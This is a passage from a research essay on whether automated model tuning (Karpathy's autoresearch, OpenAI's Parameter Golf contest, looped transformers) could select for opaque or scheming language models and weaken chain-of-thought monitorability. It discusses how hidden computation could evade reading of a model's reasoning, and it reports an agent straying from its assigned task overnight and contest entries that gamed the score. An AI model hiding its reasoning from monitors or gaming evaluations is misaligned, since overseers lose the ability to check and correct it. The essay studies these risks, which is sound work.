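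Either rule gets ordinary held-out sentences right, so a search that scored these models on such sentences would not strongly favor any one depth. If the search also rewarded speed, it would tend to select the shallow models, which fail on new structures.

The length of training mattered too. Accuracy on new structures kept rising long after ordinary accuracy had levelled off. A program would normally end the run when ordinary accuracy levels off, to save time, but at that point accuracy on new structures was still below 40% for questions and below 50% for verb forms. Earlier studies had stopped around then and concluded that transformers could not learn the structural rule. Longer training raised average accuracy to 80% on tasks where those studies had reported less than 20%.

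Murty and colleagues also used sentences from the training data alone to measure how closely a model's computation resembled combining words into nested phrases. On both tasks, the depth that generalized best scored highest on this measure. Weight size and attention sparsity did not identify that depth. In this case, an internal measurement could have ranked candidates that ordinary accuracy couldn't separate.

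Two 2026 studies of modular addition examine in more detail how settings affect this delayed learning. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports that the delay before one-layer transformers generalize is almost exactly inversely proportional to weight decay, so halving the weight decay roughly doubles the delay. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) covers 1,890 small transformers, one for each combination of 42 learning rates and 45 levels of weight decay. Some memorized their training sums and others generalized. Over much of the range, the boundary between the two lay where the product of learning rate and weight decay was constant. Each combination was run only once, always with the same seed, so the exact boundary may partly reflect chance.

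Here the two solutions eventually get different held-out scores. But a search that trains every configuration for the same short time would reject slow ones before they generalize, and a search based on training loss could fail to distinguish the two solutions.

### Equal test scores and different behaviour

The study of image classifiers by D'Amour and colleagues also includes a case simple enough to solve on paper. A standard epidemic model has two unknowns: the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.5 with D = 5 and β = 0.4 with D = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. But infections peak at about 23% of the population with the first pair and about 40% with the second.

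D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model by gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, from different starting values of D. The starting value determined which pair of numbers the fit ended on, and some of the resulting forecasts differed by orders of magnitude. A person or a search program has to choose how to set such starting values, and here that choice decided between solutions with equal scores.

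In their experiments on language models, D'Amour and colleagues varied only the random seed. They pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times for each of two tasks. In the first task, judging how similar two sentences are, every model's judgments had a correlation of between 0.87 and 0.90 with people's. The models' reliance on gender stereotypes varied much more. To measure it, the researchers correlated how much closer each model placed an occupation to "a woman" than to "a man" with the share of women in that occupation in the United States. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. In the second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, it ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, while accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%.

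More accurate models relied slightly more on stereotypes in the first task, with a correlation of 0.21, but the confidence interval reaches down to zero. In the second task, the correlation was 0.08. A search that picked the most accurate of the 100 models would therefore select for reliance on stereotypes only weakly, if at all.

D'Amour and colleagues found that the problem persisted in 30 copies of a larger image classifier, pretrained on 300 million images. The copies differed in their seeds and in how the researchers set the starting weights for fine-tuning. Their accuracy on ordinary images averaged 86.2% with a spread of 0.09 points, but on images with reduced contrast the spread was 1.9 points. Because seeds alone can cause such large differences, showing that a setting changes a trait requires training several models at each value of the setting. A search that trains each configuration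 once can't separate the effect of the setting from the effect of the seed.

### Cleaner neurons at the same loss

A neuron is easier to interpret if it responds to only one thing. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, studied which settings produce such neurons. They made artificial data from 512 features, with about eight present in each example, and compressed each example into 64 numbers. They then trained a small network with 1,024 neurons to recover the features. Because the researchers had created the features, they could check which ones activated each neuron. They counted a neuron as clean if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response when they presented the features one at a time.

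Raising the learning rate produced many more clean neurons but barely changed the final loss. At the highest rate in one set of runs, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one clean neuron, and another five had two. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features, and the researchers couldn't work out what algorithm those networks used.

They then found a second setting with a similar effect. The clean neurons tended to have negative biases (a bias is a constant added to a neuron's input). Starting every bias near −1 kept the neurons silent until they received a strong signal. A small weight decay then moved the biases towards zero until the neurons began to respond and the network could learn. Networks started this way became highly readable at every learning rate tested, with a comparable loss. About 65 neurons in each still responded to many features, but the researchers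 could explain what those neurons did.

A search on loss alone would not favor either the readable or the unreadable version of this network. It would choose a learning rate based on tiny or accidental differences in loss, and that choice would also determine how readable the network was. Choosing the starting biases deliberately would prevent this without reducing performance.

The relationship between readability and loss varied with the task and the size of the network. When the task was to compute absolute values, the networks with cleaner neurons had lower loss, so a search on loss would have favoured them. On the original task, the negative starting biases slightly worsened the loss of networks with 256 to 512 neurons and improved it for those with more neurons than features. Extra neurons made the networks more readable but increased the computation needed to run them, and removing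 connections to reduce that computation raised the loss considerably. A search that penalized computation could therefore favour less readable networks even where a search on loss would not. These toy networks have one layer of neurons and known features, so we can't tell from them how often each case occurs in a language model.

### When readability costs capability

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and found a clear trade-off in making them readable. They forced most of each model's weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which made it harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

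To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance above a set level, then counted the connections in the remaining circuit. At the same pretraining loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model. One circuit for closing quotations had nine connections. In it, one neuron detected an opening quotation mark, another recorded its type, and an attention layer copied the type to the end of the quoted text.

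A circuit in another model determined how many square brackets to close by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this signal and cause mistakes, and the model did start to leave brackets unclosed on long lists. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so studying a readable model can sometimes help explain dense models that people can't read.

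For models of a fixed total size, making the weights sparser gave smaller circuits but a worse loss. Larger models improved this tradeoff, but sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because today's chips multiply solid blocks of numbers much faster than scattered ones. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

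A search on loss with a fixed computing budget would therefore reject the sparse model. Such a search favors less readable models, which was not the case in Jermyn and colleagues' original task. If sparsity were one of the settings, the search would keep reducing it as long as the loss improved, without measuring the effect on the circuits. Longer training also lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

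It is less clear how far this applies to other kinds of readability. A small circuit can be hard to understand, and some neurons in the sparse models still served several purposes. A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), instead tested whether single weights have an explanation. It found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models do, far more than in dense ones. The comparison included one of Gao and colleagues' models and Pythia-70m, a dense language model with about 70 million parameters, so it leaves open what happens in much larger models.

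Automated search can also make a model easier to read. Gao and colleagues used a search program to tune the procedure that finds the circuits, running 256 trials for each combination of model and task. The first trials generally gave poor results, and the later ones were much better. The program tuned only the analysis, not the model's training, but it scored trials higher for small circuits as well as for good performance on the task.

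## Autoresearch: an AI agent tuning a language model on loss alone

In the toy networks, researchers changed one or two settings and then worked out what the network had learned. An automated search changes many settings and measures only the score. The best-known search of this kind on language models is autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. Karpathy was a founding employee of OpenAI and later led AI at Tesla.

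### One file, five minutes, one number

Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, divides the work among three files. A preparation file loads the text and computes the score, and the agent must leave it alone. An instruction file, which a person writes in plain English, tells the agent what to do. The training file contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop, and the agent may change anything in it. Each experiment has four steps:

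1. The agent reads the code and the earlier results, then edits the training file.
2. It trains the model for exactly five minutes on one GPU.
3. It reads the score, validation bits per byte.
4. If the score has improved, it keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the previous version.

Validation bits per byte is the loss on held-out text, measured as the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte. It doesn't depend on the size of the model's vocabulary, so it is a fair way to compare different architectures. The loop runs about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 in a night.

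The fixed time limit makes speed part of the score, so an edit that slows each training step has to improve learning enough to make up for the lost steps. Karpathy points out that the loop therefore finds the best model for a particular machine in that time, so the best depth can depend on the machine. The New Guard, a website that repeated the experiment on a consumer GPU, found that models with five or six layers scored worse because they completed fewer steps. In one of Karpathy's overnight sessions, by contrast, the agent increased the layers from eight to nine and kept the change.

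### What the agent kept

Karpathy also ran a private version for about two days on a 12-layer model from nanochat, his project for training small language models cheaply. The agent tried about 700 changes, and about 20 of them lowered the validation loss. *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (gu-log, 2026) and *Karpathy Let an AI Agent Tune His Code for 2 Days* (Dominguez, 2026) list the same main improvements.

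| Setting | What the agent changed |
|---|---|
| Attention sharpness | Added a missing multiplier, because attention was spread over too many words |
| Attention span | Widened the stretch of text that some layers can see |
| Regularization | Added it to the value embeddings, extra token information that feeds into attention |
| Weight decay | Adjusted how it varies during training |
| Optimizer | Adjusted how much weight past gradients get |
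| Initialization | Adjusted the starting weights |

None of these changes altered the depth. Karpathy then applied them to a model with 24 layers. nanochat's *Leaderboard* ranks training setups by how long eight GPUs take to train a model that matches the average score of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on 22 tests. The changes cut this time by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Much of the saving came from training on about 8% less text for the model's size.

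Karpathy checked this result more carefully than the loop checks its candidates. He trained the final model five times and looked at both the test score and the validation loss. The repeats were necessary because the test score is noisy; three of his seven runs of the previous record-holder fell short of GPT-2. The new model's average score of 0.269 comfortably exceeded the required 0.257, but its loss of 0.71808 was only slightly better than the previous record-holder's 0.71854.

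In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in a related project, and the training time fell to 1.65 hours. This time, some of the helpful changes were new architecture code, including an extra connection between layers.

### What the loop does not measure

For each experiment, the agent logs the code version, the loss, the memory used, whether it kept the change, and a short description. *auto-log-research*, another developer's adaptation, adds measurements from every training step. These records help explain why the loss changed, but they don't show how the model makes its predictions or how it behaves outside the validation text. Karpathy's run therefore provides no evidence about opacity or scheming.

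Settings chosen on a small model can end up in a large one, so the search could favor a trait such as scheming in the large model even though a 12-layer model with so little training is presumably too weak to scheme. This depends on how the small model's loss correlates with the large model's trait, and the two can be correlated even if the small model can't have the trait. Measuring that correlation would require training large models with and without the kept changes, and searching on small models is meant to avoid training large ones.

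We can't tell from the list of changes whether they would strengthen or weaken a trait such as opacity. Sharper attention might make a model easier to follow, because fewer words influence each prediction, while a wider attention span might make it harder to follow. The Clock and Pizza networks suggest only that changes to attention may affect which method a network learns.

### How much 700 decisions can select

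Only a limited amount of information can pass from the loss into the final configuration through decisions to keep or revert. If the agent keeps 20 changes out of 700, the number of possible patterns of decisions is

700! ÷ (20! × 680!) ≈ 2.5 × 10³⁸ ≈ 2¹²⁸,

so the decisions carry at most about 130 bits. Picking the best of 700 independent trials would carry at most log₂ 700, or about 9.5 bits. Autoresearch can carry more because it makes a separate decision about each change and builds on the ones it keeps.

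Whether 130 bits is a lot depends on what they select. Choosing between two algorithms takes one bit, and Hubinger thought that a gap of ten bits between schemers and other models might be easy to close. By that measure, 130 bits would be enough to matter, but the decisions depend on the loss, so they can favour a trait only to the extent that it correlates with lower loss.

The earlier estimate for the best of N trials can be adapted to a search that accumulates changes. Suppose that each edit moves the trait by a random amount, that these movements add up, and that the agent keeps the 20 best-scoring edits out of 700. If the scores are normally distributed, the kept edits average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. Let r again be the correlation between score and trait, here measured across edits, and measure the trait in standard deviations of a single edit's effect. The total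 shift is then

20 × r × 2.3,

which is about 9 when r = 0.2. Twenty edits chosen at random would typically move the trait by √20, or about 4.5, in one direction or the other. The search therefore moves the trait about two standard deviations further than random edits would, compared with 0.6 for the best of 700 independent trials.

Noise in the five-minute runs would make the real shift smaller. Nobody has measured r for any of these edits, and it could be zero or negative.

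### What the agent proposes

The 130-bit limit covers only the decisions, not the agent's choice of what to try, which can carry far more information because a single edit may contain many lines of code.

If an agent habitually writes new layers in a way that makes a model harder to read, every layer it adds will have this property, even if the property doesn't affect the loss and so isn't selected for. The habit might come from the code the agent was trained on. An agent with its own aims could also choose its proposals to serve them, but the changes in Karpathy's run are too conventional to suggest this.

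Li's study of dashcam models gives some idea of how much an agent's proposals matter. Li took 3,003 configurations that two agents had proposed and tested, and simulated drawing them in random order. After 50 draws, the best one reached an average precision of 0.988, where 1 is perfect. The best of 50 configurations also drawn at random, but from the whole search space, reached only 0.965.

This comparison doesn't fully separate proposals from selection, because the agents saw earlier scores before making their later proposals. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the 0.9245 that Li gives for the best configuration, so their difference is more informative than their levels. On a second collision dataset, architecture explained 75% of the variation in scores, compared with 94% on the first. The winning design there used a different pretrained model to extract features from the footage.

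Jeong and colleagues' system shows more directly how a language model's proposal can determine settings in the final model. The language model designs a starting architecture, and a conventional search then tries replacing parts of it. The starting architecture alone beat the best published result on 10 of 17 tasks. The search improved on it in most cases but largely kept its depth and the pattern of its layer widths.

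### Text, proteins and molecules

Karpathy's run doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing the architecture and how much from tuning hyperparameters. *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (Wijaya, 2026) separated the two in 3,106 short training runs, using a version of autoresearch and a model with about 8.6 million parameters. The data were English text, protein sequences, and drug-like molecules written as strings of characters.

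In one condition, an agent using GPT-5.4 could change anything in the training file. In another, the same agent could adjust only hyperparameters such as learning rate, batch size and weight decay. Wijaya also tested random architectures and the unchanged default. Each search had about 100 five-minute experiments, and Wijaya repeated it three to five times.

| Data | Gain of the full agent over the default, in bits per byte | Share from tuning alone | Share added by architecture changes |
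|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 0.030 | 19% | 81% |
| Proteins | 0.010 | 6% | 94% |
| Molecules | 0.010 | 151% | −51% |

On text, tuning alone lowered the loss from 1.153 to 1.147, while the full agent lowered it to 1.123. A company that let its agent adjust only numerical settings would therefore have given up about four-fifths of the gain. This gives companies a strong incentive to allow architecture changes, which also alter how a model computes more than tuning does.

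On molecules, tuning alone did better than the full agent, so its share is above 100%. Wijaya suggests that the default architecture was already nearly ideal for such simple data, so the full agent wasted experiments on changing it. Tuning alone progressed significantly faster, but the difference in final loss was not statistically significant. For proteins, neither share was significant.

### Why the order of experiments matters

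The agent found different designs for different data. The best molecule models tended to be shallower and wider, while the best text models made their attention heads share a single set of keys and values (the stored information that attention looks up). The data doesn't seem to require these differences. When Wijaya moved designs between datasets, all 41 of the agent's innovations worked on the other data with less than 1% loss of performance. Wijaya concludes that the designs differ because the search is *path-dependent*, meaning that early results influence what the agent tries next, and it ends up at one good design among several.

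However, the 1% threshold is generous. On proteins, all the search methods finished within 0.3% of one another, so almost any reasonable design would have passed. A protein design lost 0.8% when Wijaya trained it on text, about 30% of the full agent's gain on text. The clearest support comes from the best molecule design, which scored within 0.02% of the best text design on text.

A search on text could thus have ended at either of two quite different architectures with practically the same loss. If they differ in a trait such as readability, how readable the final model is may depend on what the agent happened to try early on. Researchers could then learn little about the winner of one search by inspecting the winner of another, even with the same data and the same score. They would have to repeat the whole search several times to find out whether it tends to favour a trait.

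Hardware and training time can also change the path a search takes. The New Guard found that sharing keys and values made its model worse, although Wijaya's agent kept this change when working on text. The New Guard's gains came from tuning the learning rate and widening the model, while changes to the structure did worse because they took up training time.

Longer training would also reverse some of the early decisions. Wijaya trained 20 architectures on molecules for both five minutes and two hours, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.54, which implies that roughly three in ten pairs would swap places. A loop based on five-minute runs partly selects models that learn quickly at the start. The searches that Pang and colleagues found to produce more vulnerable image classifiers did the same.

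### Whether this is ordinary engineering

Many engineers would see little new in autoresearch, because people have always tuned language models on loss. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes how people trained a small model to a fixed loss faster by changing its architecture, optimizer and data handling. If tuning on loss favoured dangerous models, decades of tuning by hand should have favoured them too. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that some critics thought autoresearch merely rediscovered AutoML, the automated search that large companies had used for years.

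The agent's discoveries were also mostly routine. Karpathy didn't consider them novel research, and he reacted to the missing regularization with "oops". Wijaya's agent rediscovered techniques already common in language models. A person chose the score, wrote the instructions and protected the evaluation code. The agent could edit only one file, which Karpathy kept small so that people could review the changes, and anyone can undo them. nanochat's maintainers may reject an improvement that bloats the code or works at only one model depth.

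This case is convincing for Karpathy's run because the model was small, the changes were familiar, and a person could read and test all 20 of them one by one. The arguments are weaker for larger searches.

People have long tuned models on loss by hand, so agents haven't created a new kind of selection. That history doesn't show that such selection is harmless, because people didn't usually measure opacity or scheming either. They did often explain their changes, though. The speedrun article, for instance, says that taking training text from more documents at a time makes the gradients less variable. An automated loop can keep a change without anyone understanding why it works. When his agent was compared to AutoML, Karpathy replied that earlier architecture search was far weaker, because his agent can write arbitrary code and learn from its experiments. If he's right, experience with the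 older methods is only a partial guide to tuning by agents.

Control over the score helps prevent cheating. Prime Intellect, a company that has run agents on one track of the NanoGPT speedrun, describes rules that fix everything except the optimizer and related settings. The rules also require results to beat the statistical noise, so that an agent can't win with a lucky seed. Instructions alone are less reliable. Cerebras' *how to stop your autoresearch loop from cheating* describes an agent that was supposed to reduce memory use overnight but spent 12 hours investigating how few of a model's weights are needed to maintain performance. The harm in that case was wasted computing time. But even an agent that follows every rule optimizes only what the score measures.

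As the earlier calculation shows, 130 bits are more than enough to choose between a few solutions, even though the decisions carry few bits compared with the billions of parameters in a large model. The limit also doesn't cover the agent's proposals.

Small edits can also have large effects, as changing the starting biases did in the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues. Such an edit is easy to undo while the model is small. Once a company has used the edit to train a large model, someone has to notice the problem and trace it to that edit, and then the company has to retrain the model. Tracing the problem is harder when later edits were chosen to work with earlier ones.

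### Use by frontier laboratories

In a post that Kahn quotes, Karpathy predicts that "all LLM frontier labs" will use these loops. He imagines groups of agents tuning small models and promoting the best ideas to larger and larger ones, with people contributing "optionally". But his training code had only 630 lines, and he accepts that the work is much more complicated for a frontier model.

Kahn reports that Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, ran autoresearch overnight on a model that uses the company's internal data. Lütke reported a 19% improvement in performance after 37 experiments.

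The public evidence from frontier laboratories is less direct. Latent Space's *Autoresearch* (2026) quotes a December 2025 interview with Yi Tay, a researcher at Google DeepMind, about what he calls "vibe training". When a training job fails, he gives the error to a coding agent and restarts the job with its fix. He checked the fixes at first but later stopped. This is repair rather than a search over configurations, but a repair can change how a model trains, and perhaps nobody read the later ones.

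METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, gives AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's coding agent, as an example of AI speeding up GPU kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations. Faster kernels can shorten training without changing what a model learns. A July 2026 METR summary cites Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. That figure covers code in general and doesn't show how much of it sets a model's architecture or regularization.

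Frontier training may also leave agents fewer improvements to find. In a July analysis, METR (2026) considers it plausible that agents can solve textbook problems well without being able to improve highly optimized frontier algorithms. METR also notes that most benchmarks of AI research either lack a human baseline or have one only at 8 or 40 hours. The nanochat changes worked at 24 layers, but that model is still tiny by frontier standards, so their success doesn't settle whether agents can improve frontier training.

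This evidence doesn't establish whether any laboratory has let an agent choose the depth or weight decay of a frontier model. Karpathy's experiment covered only pretraining, but other agents now tune post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model responds to people. The leading companies rarely publish their models' settings, so outsiders would struggle to tell from a released model whether a person or an agent had chosen them.

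## Parameter Golf: a contest for low loss that adopted looped layers

Parameter Golf, a contest that OpenAI ran in March and April 2026, produced a public record of more than 2,000 attempts to lower a language model's loss. Within a few weeks, the leading entries used looped layers, which let a model compute for longer without storing more weights. Entrants adopted them to improve their scores, and nobody measured whether they made the models harder to understand.

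### The contest

Entrants had ten minutes to train a model on eight H100 GPUs. The compressed weights and training code together had to fit in 16 MB. The score was bits per byte on held-out web text, the same measure autoresearch uses. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that over 1,000 people took part and that the "vast majority" of them mentioned using coding agents.

The contest worked much like autoresearch on a larger scale. Because every entry was public, people and agents could copy a leading one, change something and submit the result. OpenAI noticed that many submissions made only small changes to top-scoring entries.

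*Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) analysed all 2,037 pull requests, the proposed changes to the contest's shared code through which people entered. The best verified score fell from 1.2244, for the nine-layer model that OpenAI supplied, to 1.058. OpenAI later accepted an entry at 1.057. Some early gains had little to do with what the model learned. Letting the model see more of the preceding text during scoring lowered the score by 0.032 without changing the model. Storing each weight in six bits instead of eight freed about 4 MB, which entrants used for wider layers and two extra ones, for a total of 11.

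### How looping reached the leading entries

Most entrants are known only by their usernames. In *Record*, msisovic (2026) started in late March from an 11-layer model that scored 1.1194. Adding a twelfth layer improved the score to 1.1126 but made the file too large, at about 17.3 MB. So msisovic ran layers 4 and 5 (counting from 0) twice instead. The file then fitted, and the model scored about 1.118. In the entry's description, msisovic called this roughly 70% of the gain from a real twelfth layer, but by the reported scores it was less than a fifth. The improvement was too small to count as a record, and msisovic withdrew the entry.

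Looping reached the leaderboard a little later with submission 1204, also by msisovic. The submission repeated layers 4 and 5, starting midway through training, and gave the repeated layers some separate weights. It also ran the attention and feed-forward parts of some layers in parallel. OpenAI describes it as the first accepted leaderboard entry to make recurrent layers work effectively. Later entries extended the loop.

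| Submission | Layers repeated | Times each one runs | Layer runs per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1204 | 4 and 5 | 2 | 13 | 1.1063 |
| 1285 | 4 and 5 | 2 | 13 | 1.0912 |
| 1394 | 4 and 5 | 3 | 15 | 1.0856 |
| 1420 (not accepted as a record) | 4 and 5 | 4 | 17 | 1.0831 |
| 1493 | 3, 4 and 5 | 3 | 17 | 1.0810 |

Many other changes also affected these scores, so the table shows how looping spread but not its effect on the scores. The last arrangement in the table stayed standard until the contest ended.

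The size limit also affected regularization. In submission 1285, *Record*, dexhunter (2026) raised weight decay from 0.085 to 0.090 because smaller weights compress better. This saved enough space to store all 66 main weight matrices at six bits per weight. Weight decay is also one of the settings in the theoretical argument about scheming.

### Why a size limit favours reuse

A layer takes up the same space in the file however many times it runs. The standard arrangement runs layers 0 to 5, then layers 3 to 5 twice more, then layers 6 to 10, for a total of 17 layer runs from 11 stored layers.

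They do take time, and training time was limited too. leon2k2k2k, in *Improving one small model*, found that looping cut the number of tokens processed per second by 31%. Suppose a model could complete N₀ training steps without looping, a step with looping takes κ times as long, and looping starts after a fraction f of the training time. The total number of steps is then

N(f) = N₀ × (f + (1 − f)/κ).

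With N₀ = 6,500, κ = 1.458 and looping starting 35% of the way through training, this gives about 5,170 steps, a fifth fewer than without looping. To test whether looping made up for the lost steps, leon2k2k2k trained one strong recipe with and without it, using the same amount of GPU time.

| Looping starts after | Steps completed | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 6,500 | 1.0722 |
| 63% of training | 5,900 | 1.0674 |
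| 46% | 5,700 | 1.0655 |
| 35% | 5,500 | 1.0669 |
| 20% | 4,800 | 1.0661 |

Every looped model beat the one without a loop, by 0.005 to 0.007. Each row is a single run, but when other entrants repeated a run with different seeds, their scores typically varied by less than 0.001. So the benefit of looping is probably real, but the differences between starting times may be mostly noise.

A gain of this size is only 3% to 4% of the contest's total improvement. But the final record beat the previous one by just 0.001, so an entrant who refused on principle to loop layers would have needed a much larger gain elsewhere to compete.

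More looping sometimes made the score worse. abaybektursun (2026), in *Record*, added a fifth pass to the four in submission 1420, and the score got worse because the model completed too few training steps. In krishs0404 (2026), *Depth Recurrence Sweep*, the model that looped six layers instead of three completed 451 steps instead of 568, and its score was 0.163 worse. That test used one GPU for ten minutes, so the models had barely begun to learn and the lost steps mattered more than they would have in a full run.

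Heavy sharing of weights also did badly. In *Non-Record*, aazizyan (2026) spent 20 runs trying to stabilize models that loop most of their layers. The best practical design ran six stored layers as 14 and scored 1.2624, when the leaders were already near 1.12. Sharing the attention parts barely hurt the score, and most of the damage came from sharing the ordinary parts. The contest favoured a short loop in the middle of the network, but this doesn't show a general advantage for looped models.

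### The evidence from 2,037 pull requests

For each technique, Paudel and Sheshappanavar subtracted the average score of the entries that used it from the average score of those that didn't, so a positive difference means the entries that used it did better. For looping, which they found in 405 entries, the difference was 0.079, more than ten times the gain in leon2k2k2k's experiment.

Most of that difference comes from timing. Looping became common after entrants had found many other improvements, so the looped entries also had those improvements. When Paudel and Sheshappanavar compared only the 429 entries that scored below 1.10, the difference for looping was slightly negative.

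This doesn't mean that looping made strong models worse, because strong entries without a loop may have reached their scores by other means, such as mixing the model's predictions with counts of which tokens usually follow one another. Entrants also reported many of the scores themselves. Paudel and Sheshappanavar say that showing a technique's effect would require rerunning entries with only that technique switched on or off. The comparison by leon2k2k2k does this for looping, so it is better evidence, though it covers only one recipe.

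### What the loop says about opacity

A search that scored only loss under a size limit adopted a design that allows more hidden computation per parameter. The final design runs layers 55% more times per token than an ordinary network with the same 11 layers. In Carlsmith's example, this much looping would lower the break-even ratio from 1,000 to about 650, which still leaves a schemer at a large disadvantage.

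The size limit seems to have been essential to the adoption of looping. In msisovic's test, a real twelfth layer did better than looping and was ruled out only because it didn't fit. Karpathy's agent had a time limit but no such size limit, and none of the main improvements it found involved looping. A company searching for a model that has to fit on a phone has a limit like the contest's, but a company with room for more layers may have less reason to loop them.

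The extra passes might do something simple, so more hidden computation doesn't necessarily make a model more opaque. Two entrants looked at what the loop was doing, but only to improve their scores. In abaybektursun's model, each pass changed the internal representation about 63% as much as the pass before, so the later passes seem to make smaller and smaller refinements. The looped layers were also 2.2 times as sensitive to rounding as the others, because errors in their weights build up with each pass.

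In another experiment, leon2k2k2k let the model learn how to mix the outputs of successive passes. The mixing weights settled at nearly the same values from different starting points, and fixing them at those values in a new model improved the score by 0.0013. These measurements show how strongly the passes affect one another, but not what the passes compute or whether a person would find that harder to follow than an ordinary network's computation. Nobody compared looped and ordinary networks in the way that Gao and colleagues compared the circuits of sparse and dense models.

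The contest also provides no evidence about written reasoning. The models had only about 36 million parameters. *Parameter Golf*, by leon2k2k2k, includes a sample output from a model that was asked to work out 15 times 13 and started counting from 1. The machine-learning writer Raschka points out that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning in models that produce it. The contest's models were also too weak to scheme, so the contest has no direct bearing on deception.

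The contest also doesn't show that an agent would come up with looping unprompted. The organizers had named depth recurrence in advance, and researchers had published a looped transformer by 2019. People and agents worked together, and the records don't separate their contributions. For example, msisovic's first looped entry lists Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author of several code changes but doesn't record whose idea the loop was. The contest does show that once someone had proposed looping, competition on loss was enough to keep it.

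### Too many entries to inspect

OpenAI reran every entry that made the record leaderboard, but it couldn't inspect every submission by hand because on some days there were hundreds. During the contest, its staff built a triage bot from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to flag submissions for people to review.

When an entry that broke the rules scored unusually well, other agents sometimes made the problem worse by copying the idea and building on it. leon2k2k2k described one family of entries that mixed in a classical text-compression method, with claimed scores between 0.8 and 1.0. Those scores were meaningless because the probabilities added up to more than 1. The method gave no gain when the probabilities were correct.

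A subtler error appeared in submission 1420, which adjusted the model's predictions using recent text. Part of the code checked the token it was supposed to predict before deciding whether to give a hint. Another entrant noticed this, and after abaybektursun removed the faulty part, the gain from the hints fell from 0.0029 to 0.00014.

The most widespread error was in a script for preparing data. By default, it held back 10,000 documents from training, but the test used 50,000, so the models trained on 80% of the test documents. Most of the affected entrants had copied the script without knowing about the error. Someone had fixed it eight days before it became widely known, but the error returned the same day.

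AI review didn't catch every case. For the final audit, the organizer cocohearts used several Codex graders in parallel to scan 192 pull requests (*Update leaderboard with May 1 audited rows*, 2026). The first version of the results accepted an entry that had trained on test documents. The organizer removed it after leon2k2k2k noticed that its training log listed 1,499 data files, where clean entries had 80.

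The same audit led to an argument about selection. The winning entrant had submitted six variants minutes before the deadline and later closed five of them. A competitor said this amounted to running a sweep and picking the best result afterward. The entrant replied that the six were a small, planned test of changes already known to help, and the organizer let the winner stand. Someone who saw only the winning configuration would not have known about the other five.

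All of these checks concerned whether a score was valid. When a volunteer used a language model to review aazizyan's entry, the report listed the three passes and the 14 layer runs from six stored layers, then called the entry clean. This was correct, since the contest's rules allowed looping. So a review can record a change in how much hidden computation a model does without anyone treating that change as something to assess.

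Such a change can also take very little code. In *SP8192 + 4-Layer Depth Recurrence (loop_end=6)*, tashapais proposed extending the standard loop from three layers to four. Changing one default value from 5 to 6 raised the number of layer runs from 17 to 19.

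## Looped models: measuring hidden computation and its effect on visible reasoning

Unlike Parameter Golf's models, larger models can reason usefully in writing before they give a final answer. Reading this reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, is one of the main ways to oversee them. *Chain-of-thought monitorability* is how well an observer can tell from the chain of thought what drives a model's behaviour. Looping could reduce monitorability by giving a model more room to reason before it writes anything.

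### Why an ordinary transformer writes down long reasoning

A language model generates text one token at a time. To choose a token, it passes information through its layers in order, and the last layer's output determines the choice. The model then adds the token to its text and starts again from the first layer.

A standard transformer also keeps intermediate results from its layers and can look them up while working on later tokens. However, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that only layers above the one that produced a result can use it. What layer 30 computed for one token can inform layer 31 at the next token, but it can't return to layer 1 for further processing. Only the chosen token goes from the top of the network back to the bottom.

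In Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, that token carries at most 18 bits, because the model chooses from 262,144 tokens. The internal state behind the choice consists of 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 18,000 bits. To use the rest of that state in its first layers, the model has to write it out over many tokens or compute it again.

Suppose a problem has 500 steps, each of which needs the result of the step before, and a network can do only 50 such steps per token. The network has to write down partial results and continue from them, and people can read those results too. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls this the "necessity to think out loud". The argument applies only to tasks with long chains of dependent steps, because a transformer can do a huge number of calculations in parallel without writing any of them down. The paper also acknowledges that written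 reasoning is an incomplete record and can drift from ordinary language.

### Looping and other ways around the limit

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. Its first layers turn the text into an internal state, a core block updates that state repeatedly, and the last layers turn the result into a token. Running the core 32 times makes the model 132 layers deep. The researchers varied the number of passes at random during training so that users could choose the number later. With more passes, the model's score on a set of easy science questions rose from 49% to 70%, though the last increase in passes added less than half a point.

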